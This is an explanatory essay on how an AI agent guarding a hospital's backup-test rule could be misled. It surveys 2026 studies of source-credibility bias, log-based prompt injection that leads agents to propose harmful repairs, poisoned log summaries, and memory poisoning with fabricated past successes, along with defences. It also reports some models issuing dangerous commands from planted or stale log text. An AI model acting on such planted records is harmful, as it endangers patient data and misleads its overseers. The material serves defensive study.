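The agent may find records that conflict. Suppose the hospital's official policy register still lists the restore-test rule, while a wiki page lists it as retired. A person would normally ask who maintains each page and which one is authoritative.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how source names alone affect such a choice. They gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) two tables about an invented person, building or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because everything was invented, its training could not help. The researchers asked each question first without sources and then with a source attached to each table. They measured

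source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the version in table A. If a model gives table A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media account, its preference for the agency is 20 points. The team showed every pair in both orders, since models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

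The 13 models largely agreed. Overall, they ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media accounts. All of them preferred a table with a named source to one labelled as having no source. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while academic titles made little difference. Every source in the experiment was fictional, so an official-sounding name was enough to produce the effect. A fake notice from an invented "Data Retention Office" might gain credibility in the same way.

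Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against social media accounts that supported the other version. When two accounts each supplied an identical table, all 13 models switched to the social media version, and the preference measure moved by an average of 34 points. When the team listed both accounts above a single table, so that two sources agreed but the text appeared only once, the measure moved by about 6 points and the models still preferred the government table. When the team showed the same table twice from one account, which added no new source, the measure moved by 30 points and the models switched again.

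The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text rather than to independent agreement. In the hospital, an attacker could exploit this by pasting the false notice into a ticket and a meeting note as well as the wiki. Employees might also spread the notice by quoting it in good faith. The agent would then find the claim three times, although all three copies came from one author.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability of about 12% or less, even though they had no good way to decide between the tables.

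Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a reliable test either. The team compared the models' stated preferences with their behaviour in 195 cases. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger, and in 38 it was the opposite of what the model did when it had to choose.

This experiment was simpler than the hospital's problem. The models picked an answer without reasoning first, both versions were equally plausible, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. An agent built on a stronger model might notice that three pages contain the same paragraph.

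### Precise figures can outweigh seniority

Stronger models that do reason before answering have a related weakness. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Amazon researchers Rohan Pradhan and Steve Goley tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and three Claude 4.5 models. They gave each model a workplace message thread in which four sources, including a senior authority and an internal analyst, disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. Over more than a million trials, they varied only how the analyst presented the estimate, who agreed with whom, and a few details about the sources.

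Their main measure was

reliance on the analyst = (y − c) / (a − c),

where y is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources that took a side. A result of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the analyst.

In some trials the analyst described a sound method but reported impossible statistics. For example, one message gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400 customers. A confidence interval allows for sampling error, and a sample of that size would normally give one of about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require a sample of millions.

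When the other three sources all disagreed with the analyst, adding valid statistics to the method increased the models' reliance on the analyst's estimate. Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. When the analyst used jargon from an unrelated field, the models relied on the estimate only slightly more than on a bare number.

The analyst could also outweigh the senior source. Pradhan and Goley calculated each participant's share of the total influence on a model's estimate. With equal weighting, each of the four would have 25%. On the customer question, the analyst's share with Claude Opus 4.5 was 29% for a bare claim, 72% with a sound method and valid statistics, and 60% with impossible statistics, which was still more than the other three participants combined.

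The models could often find the error. When the researchers showed them only the analyst's customer claim and asked for a statistical review, each of the six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. None found a subtler error in a marketing example more than 23% of the time. In the message thread, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15.4% of its written reasoning, and it still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those cases.

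In one case, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while the analyst put it at 49% with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspicious, but then decided to give the analyst significant weight and estimated retention at 52% to 55%. By the formula above, its reliance on the analyst was between 0.82 and 0.91.

A fake retirement notice could contain the same kind of error. It might claim that 300 successful restore tests show that the failure rate is below 0.01%. They can't show that, because 300 passes would be likely even at a failure rate of 0.1%. The hospital's agent has the test count in its own records and could do this calculation. The experiment suggests that it might not if the notice also describes a plausible review by the storage team. The experiment is again an analogy, because estimating a number from a message thread is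 a different task from deciding whether a rule still applies.

A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for. It reduced Opus 4.5's reliance on the analyst by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible, but also by 0.18 when they were valid. No operator could write such a checklist without knowing the attack in advance, and an agent made more suspicious this way might reject some genuine retirement notices as well as some fake ones.

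## What can forged logs and incident reports do?

Logging software copies some of its text from whoever was using the system, including people with no account at the hospital. The hospital's agent may still trust a log more than a wiki page, because software writes the log automatically and has no motive to mislead.

### Which parts of a log an outsider writes

Programs usually copy failed input into the error message so that engineers can see what the user was trying to do. A web server that can't find a page records the address the visitor typed, and a login system records the username someone tried. An outsider can therefore get text into a company's logs by sending requests that are likely to fail, as Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues explain in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2026).

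Suppose a patient tries to upload a document to the hospital's website and the upload fails. The log entry might contain these fields:

| Field | Source | How far an outsider controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hospital's server | Can choose when to upload |
| Error code | Hospital's software | Can trigger some errors but can't write the code |
| Network address | The connection | Can choose among the addresses available to them |
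| File name | The patient | Can write almost anything |
| Browser description | The patient's browser | Can write almost anything |

Cloud storage services also record file names and browser descriptions exactly as they receive them, so outsiders can put their own text in the logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) recommends separating these fields from the ones the provider generates, then having software shorten the outsiders' text and mark it as data before a model reads it. The paper's prototype, an agent that investigates intruders, uses only the provider's fields to group related events, but doesn't yet implement the other protections.

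Even log fields that the system generates can mislead an agent. Someone who sends a thousand bad requests produces a thousand accurate error codes, which can look like a real fault in the system.

### Agents that proposed harmful repairs

Pasquini's team used this weakness against AI agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. Their attacker had no account and no inside knowledge. The attack software sent failing requests to a public website, each containing a false explanation of the errors and a supposed fix. The errors set off an alert, and the agent read the logs to find the cause. In one case, it concluded that the web server was too old for the site's encryption settings and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker had named.

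The team tested three sample applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The repairs were to install software from the attacker's source, return to a version with a known security hole, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials. It did so in 84% of trials with GPT-4.1 and 96% with GPT-4o. Even the most resistant pairing of agent design and model proposed the harmful repair 82% of the time.

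The attack was least successful on a hotel booking site, where the attacker could plant text only in web addresses. The software garbled the text's spaces and punctuation, but the attack still succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 97% on a social network.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten ordinary prompt injections, three times each, against the combination that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half the trials. The texts that had worked earlier also named an action, but they presented it as the solution to the problem the agent was already working on. Two of three commercial or research tools for detecting prompt injection missed all of these texts, and the third caught 15%.

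The agents sometimes made the false story more convincing. In the web server case, the agent looked up the server's exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. A human reviewer would have seen accurate internal details supporting a false cause. The hospital's agent could do the same by adding the real date of the storage migration to a false account of why restore tests ended.

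These trials may have been easier for the attacker than a real incident. The applications had no underlying fault, so the agents had no true explanation to find instead of the false one. The team also counted an attack as successful when the agent proposed the repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. The agents were looking for the cause of an error, while the hospital's agent is looking for the reason behind a rule, but a planted entry can supply the answer in either case.

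Newer models vary widely in how often they follow commands they find in logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave eight models tools that appeared to run commands but only recorded them. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet still issued a different dangerous command in 19.4% of those trials, but never did so when the logs were harmless.

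Some models issued dangerous commands even without an attacker. Llama did so in 44% of trials with Shah's harmless logs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 18%. These logs included reports of incidents that staff had already resolved, to test whether models would repeat the old repairs. Devstral 2 justified a planted command by explaining that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

Telling the agents to investigate without making any fixes reduced the rate of planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama, which stayed at 30%. While the hospital's agent researches the rule, an operator could give it the same instruction and deny it permission to delete anything. That would prevent an immediate deletion, but the agent could still reach the wrong conclusion and act on it later.

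### Removing the outsider's text

Pasquini's team also built a defence that hides the outsider's text from the agent. Before deployment, the defence sends a unique marker through every input it can find and creates templates for the log entries where the marker appears. When the agent requests a log, the defence replaces each outsider-written value with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors. The original log stays intact for human investigators.

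When the team repeated its attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. To test whether the defence hindered normal work, the researchers gave an agent 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, three times each, with no attacker present. It succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts without the defence and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The test covered only a few kinds of fault, and the agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time, with or without the defence, so those tasks couldn't reveal any harm from it. The defence could do more harm when the outsider's text contains the clue to the fault. If a restore fails because of an unusual character in a patient's file name, an agent that sees only "File#7" may never find out why.

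The defence also depends on finding every place where outside text enters the logs, and on those entries having a regular structure. It suits a server log much better than a post-mortem, which is almost entirely free text. If the hospital hid all the free text in its post-mortem, the agent couldn't read the rationale it was looking for.

He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, store free text separately instead of deleting it. Their agents first see structured facts, such as a service changing from "ready" to "failed", and can request the text if they need it. In tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, planted instructions took control of the agent in 39 of 50 trials with ordinary text logs and in none of 50 with the new format. In 48 of the 50 trials with the new format, the agent reached a diagnosis without opening the text. The hospital's agent would probably have to open it, because a status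 change can't show why a rule exists.

### Summaries that leave out the attack

An agent with thousands of log entries to read may rely on a summary. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested how planted text affects three tasks that security analysts give to models: summarising logs, classifying each entry as harmless, suspicious or malicious, and recommending a response. The researchers tested each combination of attack, task and defence on 200 artificial log entries. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, and only those 120 contained planted text.

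The model ran with either no defence or one of three defences. The first marked each field as untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases, and the third instead limited the model to fixed answers. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded in hiding or playing down the attack.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields marked untrusted | Phrases filtered | Fixed answers |
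|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification, false claim of authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, fake final verdict | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary, false claim of authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, fake final verdict | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
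| Response, false claim of authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, fake final verdict | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never worked in classification. Text that seemed to come from a security administrator was much more effective, and text formatted to look like the end of the log followed by a verdict almost always corrupted summaries produced without defenses. These summaries usually omitted the attack or described it in milder terms and rarely called it harmless outright, so a monitor that looked only for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

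Summarising gives a model more ways to go wrong because it has to decide what to leave out. If the hospital's agent reads a summary that omits a failed restore, it learns no more about the failure than if someone had deleted the entry. An outsider who can't delete entries might still cause the omission if the entry included text they had written, such as the name of the file that failed to restore.

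The experiment used one older model, GPT-4o-mini, which had no tools and read only artificial logs, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Such figures can quickly become outdated, as Pandey and Bhujang's own results show. They built a simple simulator from earlier research on prompt injection, and it predicted that direct commands would succeed in 92% of undefended classifications, but none succeeded with the real model.

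### A judge that ignored forged records

A November 2026 experiment by Noor and Jiang, reported in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found no effect from forged records. They studied a defence that writes a new security rule when a judge model reviews an agent's actions and decides that they caused harm. The researchers planted fake audit logs, system notices and receipts claiming that a harmful action had succeeded. The judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did not accept the false claim in any of 10 cases, and it correctly detected real harmful actions in comparison cases.

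Ten cases can rule out a very high failure rate but not a moderate one. If forgeries fooled the judge a quarter of the time, it would have about a 6% chance of getting ten independent cases right. The researchers also designed the ten cases themselves, and an attacker who kept trying might find a better forgery.

The judge could also check each forged receipt, such as one for adding a stranger to a private channel, against a list of what the agent had actually done. Pasquini's agents had no similar list of true causes against which to check the false explanation. The difference in results may therefore come from the available evidence as much as from the newer model, though no experiment has separated the two.

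If the hospital's agent keeps a reliable list of its own restore tests, it is in the same position as the judge when someone forges a record of one. It has no such list for a failure that happened years before the hospital installed it. The forgeries also claimed that harm had occurred, but an attacker who wants to undermine the backup rule would claim that there was no harm or that the danger had passed.

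### Three forgeries in the hospital's records

An attacker could invent a cause for the original failure, falsely report that someone had fixed the real cause, or remove a real failure from the log. These forgeries leave different traces, so the agent needs different records to expose each one.

If the attacker invents a cause by editing the post-mortem, any old versions that the wiki keeps will reveal the change. If the attacker adds a second post-mortem instead, there is no earlier version to compare, although its creation date may be suspiciously late. The equipment register could expose a forgery, for example by showing that the hospital had scrapped the supposedly faulty tape drive before the failure, but a careful attacker would choose equipment that was in use at the time. Records that other people made during the outage, such as the original repair tickets or the storage supplier's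 support file, would be better evidence.

An incident report can give the wrong cause even when there was no attacker. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that models often invent plausible causes when given brief incident reports. In one case, a model attributed a file-upload failure to a general problem with a service or database, when the real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic. If the hospital lets a model draft its post-mortems, a guess like this could become the official rationale for a rule.

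A false report of a fix is usually easier to check, because a real repair changes something besides the report. If the reported fix was a software update, the agent can look up the version now running. It can also look for the change request, the installation record or the supplier's invoice. These checks can expose a repair that never happened, but a real update might still leave the original fault in place.

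The agent should get these records directly from the systems that hold them, because an attacker can write a false origin into the report as easily as a false repair. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple check of information's origin in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The solution was to have the surrounding software link each result to the request that produced it and ignore any claim of origin inside the text.

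Deleting the record of a real failure is the hardest forgery to notice because it leaves no false statement to check. If the system numbers its entries, a jump from 1041 to 1043 shows that one is missing. An attacker who can renumber the entries can hide the gap, so some systems also calculate a short code, called a fingerprint, from the contents of each batch of records and store it in the next batch. If someone removes a batch from the middle, the fingerprint stored in the following batch no longer matches the batch before it.

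An attacker could still remove the newest records without leaving a gap. To guard against this, the system built by He and Yu regularly stores the latest number and fingerprint somewhere else. It detected all 500 changes and deletions they tried. In 30 further trials, they interrupted the network, and the system warned each time that the records were incomplete. But it can't detect a failure that the monitoring software never recorded, and the guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't control the software that creates or accepts the records. The hospital's agent shouldn't have permission to change this log either, because an attacker who misled the agent could use it to erase the evidence.

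Without such a system, the hospital might still have evidence in its accounts. Suppose another hospital in the group paid an outside company $1,000 for each of 40 restore tests, and one failed. If an attacker deletes the failure, the log will list 39 tests while the invoices total $40,000. If the attacker changes "failed" to "passed", both records will show 40 tests, so the invoices won't reveal the change. The testing company's own report of the failed test would expose either forgery, unless the attacker can edit it too.

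Even a complete set of matching records can omit a failure that no one noticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 incidents in an AI agent system over about eight weeks. In each, every automated indicator looked normal for a time while the system was failing or after it had failed. An attacker who wanted to hide the failure during that time would have had nothing to delete. Because the study includes only incidents with this feature, it can't show how common they are.

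## How do false records become part of the agent's own experience?

Suppose the hospital's staff discover the fake retirement page and delete it from the wiki. The agent may still skip the restore test, because its memory contains its own note from March about the storage migration, next to notes about jobs it really did.

### From a page to a memory

A false record affects a later task only if the agent writes it into memory, retrieves it and relies on it, according to Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. Memory software usually shortens or rewords what the agent read, so a false claim may lose the words that would have matched a later search. Across four memory systems and four published attacks, searches found planted text 93.1% of the time when the researchers stored it unchanged, but 77.9% when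 the memory software processed it first.

Rewording can also help the attacker by removing a claim's source. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a web page that recommends resuming a workflow when setting up a monitor. The memory software may store this as the user's own workflow, although the user never mentioned it. On tasks adapted from a standard agent benchmark, at least 95.8% of the stored memories presented outside content as the user's history or as an established procedure. The models that wrote these memories were mostly small and old, and were not told to track sources. A filter for prompt injections made no difference, since the reworded memories no longer looked like injections. The researchers propose that a summary should never give a claim more authority than its least trustworthy source.

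Larger, newer systems can lose track of where information came from too. Dabirsiaghi (2026) found in *Compaction Laundering* that five of nine open-source coding agents lose the record of who said what when they summarise a long conversation.

How freely an agent writes to memory strongly affects whether it stores false records. Some agents have standing instructions to save any useful information, and such an agent could save a false retirement notice as a fact about the hospital without any command to do so. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted false facts of this type in material that two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, read during ordinary tasks. HERMES stored 64.5% of them and OpenClaw 8.3%. Of the facts each agent stored, 42.1% influenced HERMES in a later session and 5.9% influenced OpenClaw. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success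 rate for the attack of about 27% on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES has broader instructions about what to save, and it loads its saved memories into the model's context at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search for them. The experiment can't show how other models would behave. In some tests, the researchers also supplied the planted text directly instead of letting the agent find it.

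Assistants that read email are exposed to the same problem. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent planted emails to five types of agent. One email claimed that a colleague's address had changed, which is a false update like a fake retirement notice. The agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

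### Past successes that never happened

Some agents keep records of tasks they have completed, look up similar ones, and copy what worked. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, December 2025) showed how an attacker could add invented successes to those records. The attacker supplied an ordinary-looking document containing code, and the agent created the false records itself when it ran the code.

The memory held 100 sound past cases and 10 unsafe ones that had been planted. One planted case recommended skipping strict checks on a data file and marking the validation as passed. The planted cases had labels such as "validated" and "safe". The researchers then gave 12 ordinary requests to a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. Of the 48 items it retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were planted, although planted cases made up only 9.1% of the 110 in memory. The agent combined the results of a keyword search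 and a search by meaning, so a planted case needed to rank highly in only one of them.

This result measures only retrieval. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts unsafe shortcuts, but they did not count how often it did. They wrote the cases and the requests themselves, tested only one agent, and assumed that the attacker knew which files it would read. They suggest that an agent could sign the cases it has actually completed, but they did not test this.

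Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, later measured how MemoryGraft affects behaviour, using school maths problems instead of data analysis. The attack succeeded in 52.6% of cases, but in 5.4% when another model first checked the inputs and memories for unsafe or illogical content.

The hospital's agent might find a forged case in which it deleted 40 old backups without running restore tests and lost nothing. A checker might reject this as unsafe or accept it as routine housekeeping. Dash and colleagues tested how well existing filters catch planted memories. The best filter caught 84.4% of texts with recognisable signs of an attack, but only 42.5% of texts that read like ordinary facts or past cases.

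### Fabricated records and missing ones

An attacker can also corrupt the evidence from which the agent draws its own lessons. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,016 cases from settings such as customer support, software development and document handling, each with a clean and a poisoned version. In most of the tests, a model read a few past records and wrote itself a lesson of at most 120 words. It then decided what to do in a new situation, where it could see the lesson but not the original records.

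The researchers corrupted this process in five ways. They wrote a false lesson directly into memory, replaced genuine records with fabricated ones, chose genuine records that made a special case look general, kept a misleading selection of genuine records, or presented the same records in a misleading order.

They counted a question as eligible only if the model chose the correct action both with no memory and with the clean memory. The attack success rate was

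eligible questions on which the poisoned memory produced the attacker's action ÷ all eligible questions.

This keeps a model's ordinary mistakes out of the result. It also means each model had a different set of eligible questions, so the rates below are not a strict safety ranking. The rates come from the multiple-choice version of the test.

| Model | False lesson | Fabricated records | Special case made to look general | Misleading selection | Misleading order |
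|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 19.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.7% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.0% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1% | 71.8% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.6% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 95.1% |

Average rates were higher for every model when it answered in its own words, although that version used a somewhat different set of questions.

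In the fabricated-records test, a model typically read four records, three of them forged. In one case, the correct policy was to keep support tickets from different customers separate. According to a forged record, merging such tickets had worked well. Nothing in the records indicated which were genuine, so the test can't show whether a model would have checked their origin if it could.

A misleading selection of genuine records misled five of the six models more often than fabricated records did. For each case, the researchers had about nine genuine records, and the model learned from four of them. The clean version also used four, and the model answered every eligible question correctly with those, so a shortage of records can't explain the errors.

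Omission works because what the agent learns depends on which cases it compares. Suppose the hospital's agent has records of nine old backups. Five held training videos, and their replacements all passed the restore test. Four held patient databases, and each time the test exposed a fault in the new backup before the agent deleted the old one. If the memory keeps only four of the video records, the agent will conclude that restore tests never find faults. Checking those records one by one would reveal nothing wrong, because each is authentic and true, but together they are not typical of the nine.

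This can happen without an attacker. If three of 300 restore tests had failed and the memory software kept 30 of the records at random, it would lose all three failures about 73% of the time.

Giving the models the full set of records largely solved the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the correct action on 28.8% of the eligible questions after learning from the misleading selection and on 96.2% after learning from the full set. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 47.6% to 93.7%. The full set also contained more records, but that would be true in the hospital as well. If the agent can still read the complete test log, it should check the log before acting on a lesson that permits a deletion.

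The researchers chose the misleading selections themselves, so their rates don't show how hard it would be for an attacker to control what a real agent keeps. One possible method is to repeat false claims in the material an agent is reading, as Dash and colleagues did, so that the agent will treat them as important when it summarises its history. OpenClaw stored the claims in 45.1% of their tests and HERMES in 85.2%.

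The order of the records mattered because the model revised a single lesson after reading each one, and the misleading order ended with the records that favoured the attacker's action. When the memory instead stored every record separately and searched for relevant ones, changing the order altered none of 209 decisions. Even with separate storage, however, fabricated records led to the attacker's action on 50.2% of eligible questions.

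Pan and colleagues also tried five defences on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The most effective one against fabricated records, Task Shield, checks whether remembered text and proposed answers serve the user's task. It lowered the attack's success rate only from 66.2% to 60.7%, and a keyword filter had no effect. A-MemGuard, which looks for records that suggest a different line of reasoning from the rest, lowered the success rate of a misleading order of records from 56.8% to 21.4%. For a misleading selection of records, the rate went from 68.9% to 69.9%, perhaps because the conflicting records were already gone. The researchers had to adapt Task Shield and A-MemGuard to their test, and none of the defences had information about where a record came from.

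None of the models in MemForm had an operator's rule telling it which action to take. The hospital's agent does, which might make it more resistant to a bad lesson, so these results apply to the hospital only by analogy.

### Lessons applied in the wrong place

A lesson can be correct for the cases that produced it but wrong for other cases. *MemForm* tested this by giving models genuine successes that made a special case look like a general rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then chose the correct action on 99.4% of questions where the lesson applied and 26.7% of questions where it didn't. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% and 52.0%.

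The hospital could easily miss this fault. Suppose the head of data protection really has retired the restore test for training videos, but the agent remembers only that old backups no longer need testing. It will handle every video archive correctly, so a supervisor who checks those jobs will find no mistakes. The error appears only when the agent reaches the patient records and skips their restore test too. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an accidental success may become a general strategy if the agent doesn't store its source and context.

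Someone with ordinary user access may be able to cause such a mistake deliberately. In the OEP experiments, Wang and colleagues gave agents unusual problems whose correct solutions would fail on ordinary problems. They warned of disaster if the agent solved the problem any other way. When the agents reviewed these cases, they often turned the unusual solution into a general rule. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 59.1% of maths questions, 52.0% of medical questions and 71.9% of tasks that used software tools.

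When the researchers left out the warnings, the attack's success rates fell to between 10% and 18%. Mixing in many normal cases also greatly weakened the attack, which fits MemForm's finding that models learn better from the full set of records. A checker for false or harmful content helped less because every solution was correct. It lowered the success rate on maths questions only to 40.3%.

The attack also reduced the accuracy of newer models. An OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the maths questions correctly when it learned from normal experience and 28.6% after the attack. On medical questions its accuracy fell less, from 93.1% to 69.4%.

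These warnings made agents follow a learned rule too strictly, whereas an attacker who wants a backup deleted needs the agent to relax a rule. A warning that old backups would soon fill the disks and stop the hospital's systems might persuade the agent to do so, but the study did not test warnings that conflict with an existing safety rule.

### How long a false memory lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents through 155 sequences of tasks to see how planted text affects later work. They added a malicious instruction to one tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. Because they planted an instruction rather than a forged record, the study is better evidence about how long memories last than about how persuasive a false record would be.

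The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, when all the tasks in a sequence were of a similar type.

| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Retrieved it in later tasks | Followed it in later tasks | Sequences with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
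| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the instruction, so most of the difference between systems arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, could keep the complete text but return only a list of facts that left out the instruction. Adapting the wording to each memory system made the attack stronger. With wording adapted to Letta, the agent followed the instruction in 46.3% of later tasks.

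A long history of harmless conversations weakened the effect. When the memory already held about 50 of them and the agent did several types of work, it followed the instruction in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks. With Memora, though, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of sequences, and one success may be enough to cause harm if the action is irreversible, such as deleting a backup.

The false memory can also lead to new ones, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may record what it did and later retrieve that record. With the adapted wording, 37% to 63% of the later tasks in which the agent retrieved planted content involved content from a memory written or altered after the original attack.

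In the hospital, this could turn a false record into real experience. The agent trusts its March note, deletes a backup in April without a restore test, and records the job as a success. The April record is authentic because the agent did the work. The job will look like a success even if the new backup is unusable, because nobody will find out until someone needs the archive. After a few such jobs, the agent has several authentic records in favour of skipping the test.

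Deleting the March note would leave those records in place, and even a direct correction may not be enough. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an outdated memory can still influence an agent's answer after the agent has recognised the newer one, and *MemSecBench* (2026) treats corrections and deletions that fail to take effect as a separate type of memory failure. To undo the attack, the hospital would have to find every note and past case that depended on the fake page, which is very difficult if the agent never recorded where its notes came from.

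## How much should a found document change the agent's mind?

A retirement notice is evidence that a rule is obsolete, even though it might be forged. Its weight depends on how often an agent would find such a notice when the rule is still in force. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. The hospital's figures here are illustrative.

### 545 notices, 95 of them wrong

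Imagine 10,000 rules like the hospital's restore-test rule. Suppose 5% of them, or 500, are obsolete, meaning that the right person has retired them and the danger has gone. The other 9,500 are still in force and still needed. (In reality someone might retire a rule while the danger remains, but two cases are enough for the calculation.)

An agent searches for a retirement notice for each rule. It finds one for 450 of the 500 obsolete rules (90%) and for 95 of the 9,500 rules still in force (1%). Those 95 notices exist because somebody forged the notice, made an honest mistake, or wrote it about something else. If the hospital's agent has found one of these 545 notices, there is a 95 in 545 chance, or about 17%, that its rule is still needed.

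In symbols, d is the chance of finding a notice if the rule is obsolete, and f is the chance of finding one if the rule is still in force. Then

odds that the rule is obsolete, after the notice = odds before × d/f.

The prior odds that the rule is no longer needed are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying them by d/f, which is 0.9/0.01 = 90, gives posterior odds of about 4.7. The chance that the rule is still needed is then 1/(1 + 4.7), or 17%.

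In this example, 17% of the notices are false even though f is 1%, because rules in force greatly outnumber obsolete ones. It is easy to confuse the two percentages.

The three causes of a false notice each add to f. Suppose forgery accounts for 0.5 points of the 1%, honest error for 0.2 and misapplied notices for 0.3. A check that eliminated every forgery would halve f, leaving the errors and misapplied notices. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, similarly distinguishes the chance that a witness reports real evidence correctly from the chance that the evidence is mistaken or fabricated.

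### When is 83% enough?

The notice has raised the chance that the rule is obsolete from 5% to 83%. Whether that justifies skipping the test depends on the costs. Skipping it saves $1,000 either way. If the rule is obsolete, skipping the test costs nothing. Suppose that if the rule is still needed, one new backup in 1,000 is unusable, and deleting the old backup in that case costs the hospital $10 million. Skipping the test then costs $10,000 on average.

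Doctors face the same choice when they treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic formula, which Pauker and Kassirer derived. Treatment pays when the probability of disease is above

1 / (1 + B/H),

where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. For the hospital, B is the $1,000 saved if the rule is obsolete, and H is $10,000 − $1,000 = $9,000. The threshold is therefore 90%, so overriding pays only if the chance that the rule is still needed is below 10%.

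At 17%, skipping the test saves $1,000 but costs about $1,740 on average. With the same prior and d, the chance falls below 10% only when f is below about 0.5%. The check that eliminated all forgeries would barely be enough. The calculation also treats a $10 million loss as no worse than ten thousand losses of $1,000, and a hospital responsible for patients' records might reasonably reject that assumption.

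### What 300 clean tests add

The agent has also run 300 restore tests without a failure. If one new backup in 1,000 were unusable, a run like that would occur 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, of the time. If the rule is obsolete and new backups always work, it would occur every time. The clean run therefore multiplies the odds that the rule is obsolete by only 1/0.74, or 1.35. The chance that the rule is still needed falls from 17% to about 14%, provided the 5% starting figure did not already include the tests' results. The agent would need 642 clean tests to bring that chance below 10%.

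After n tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. This shortcut is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations with no complications, and applied it to series of more than 30 patients.

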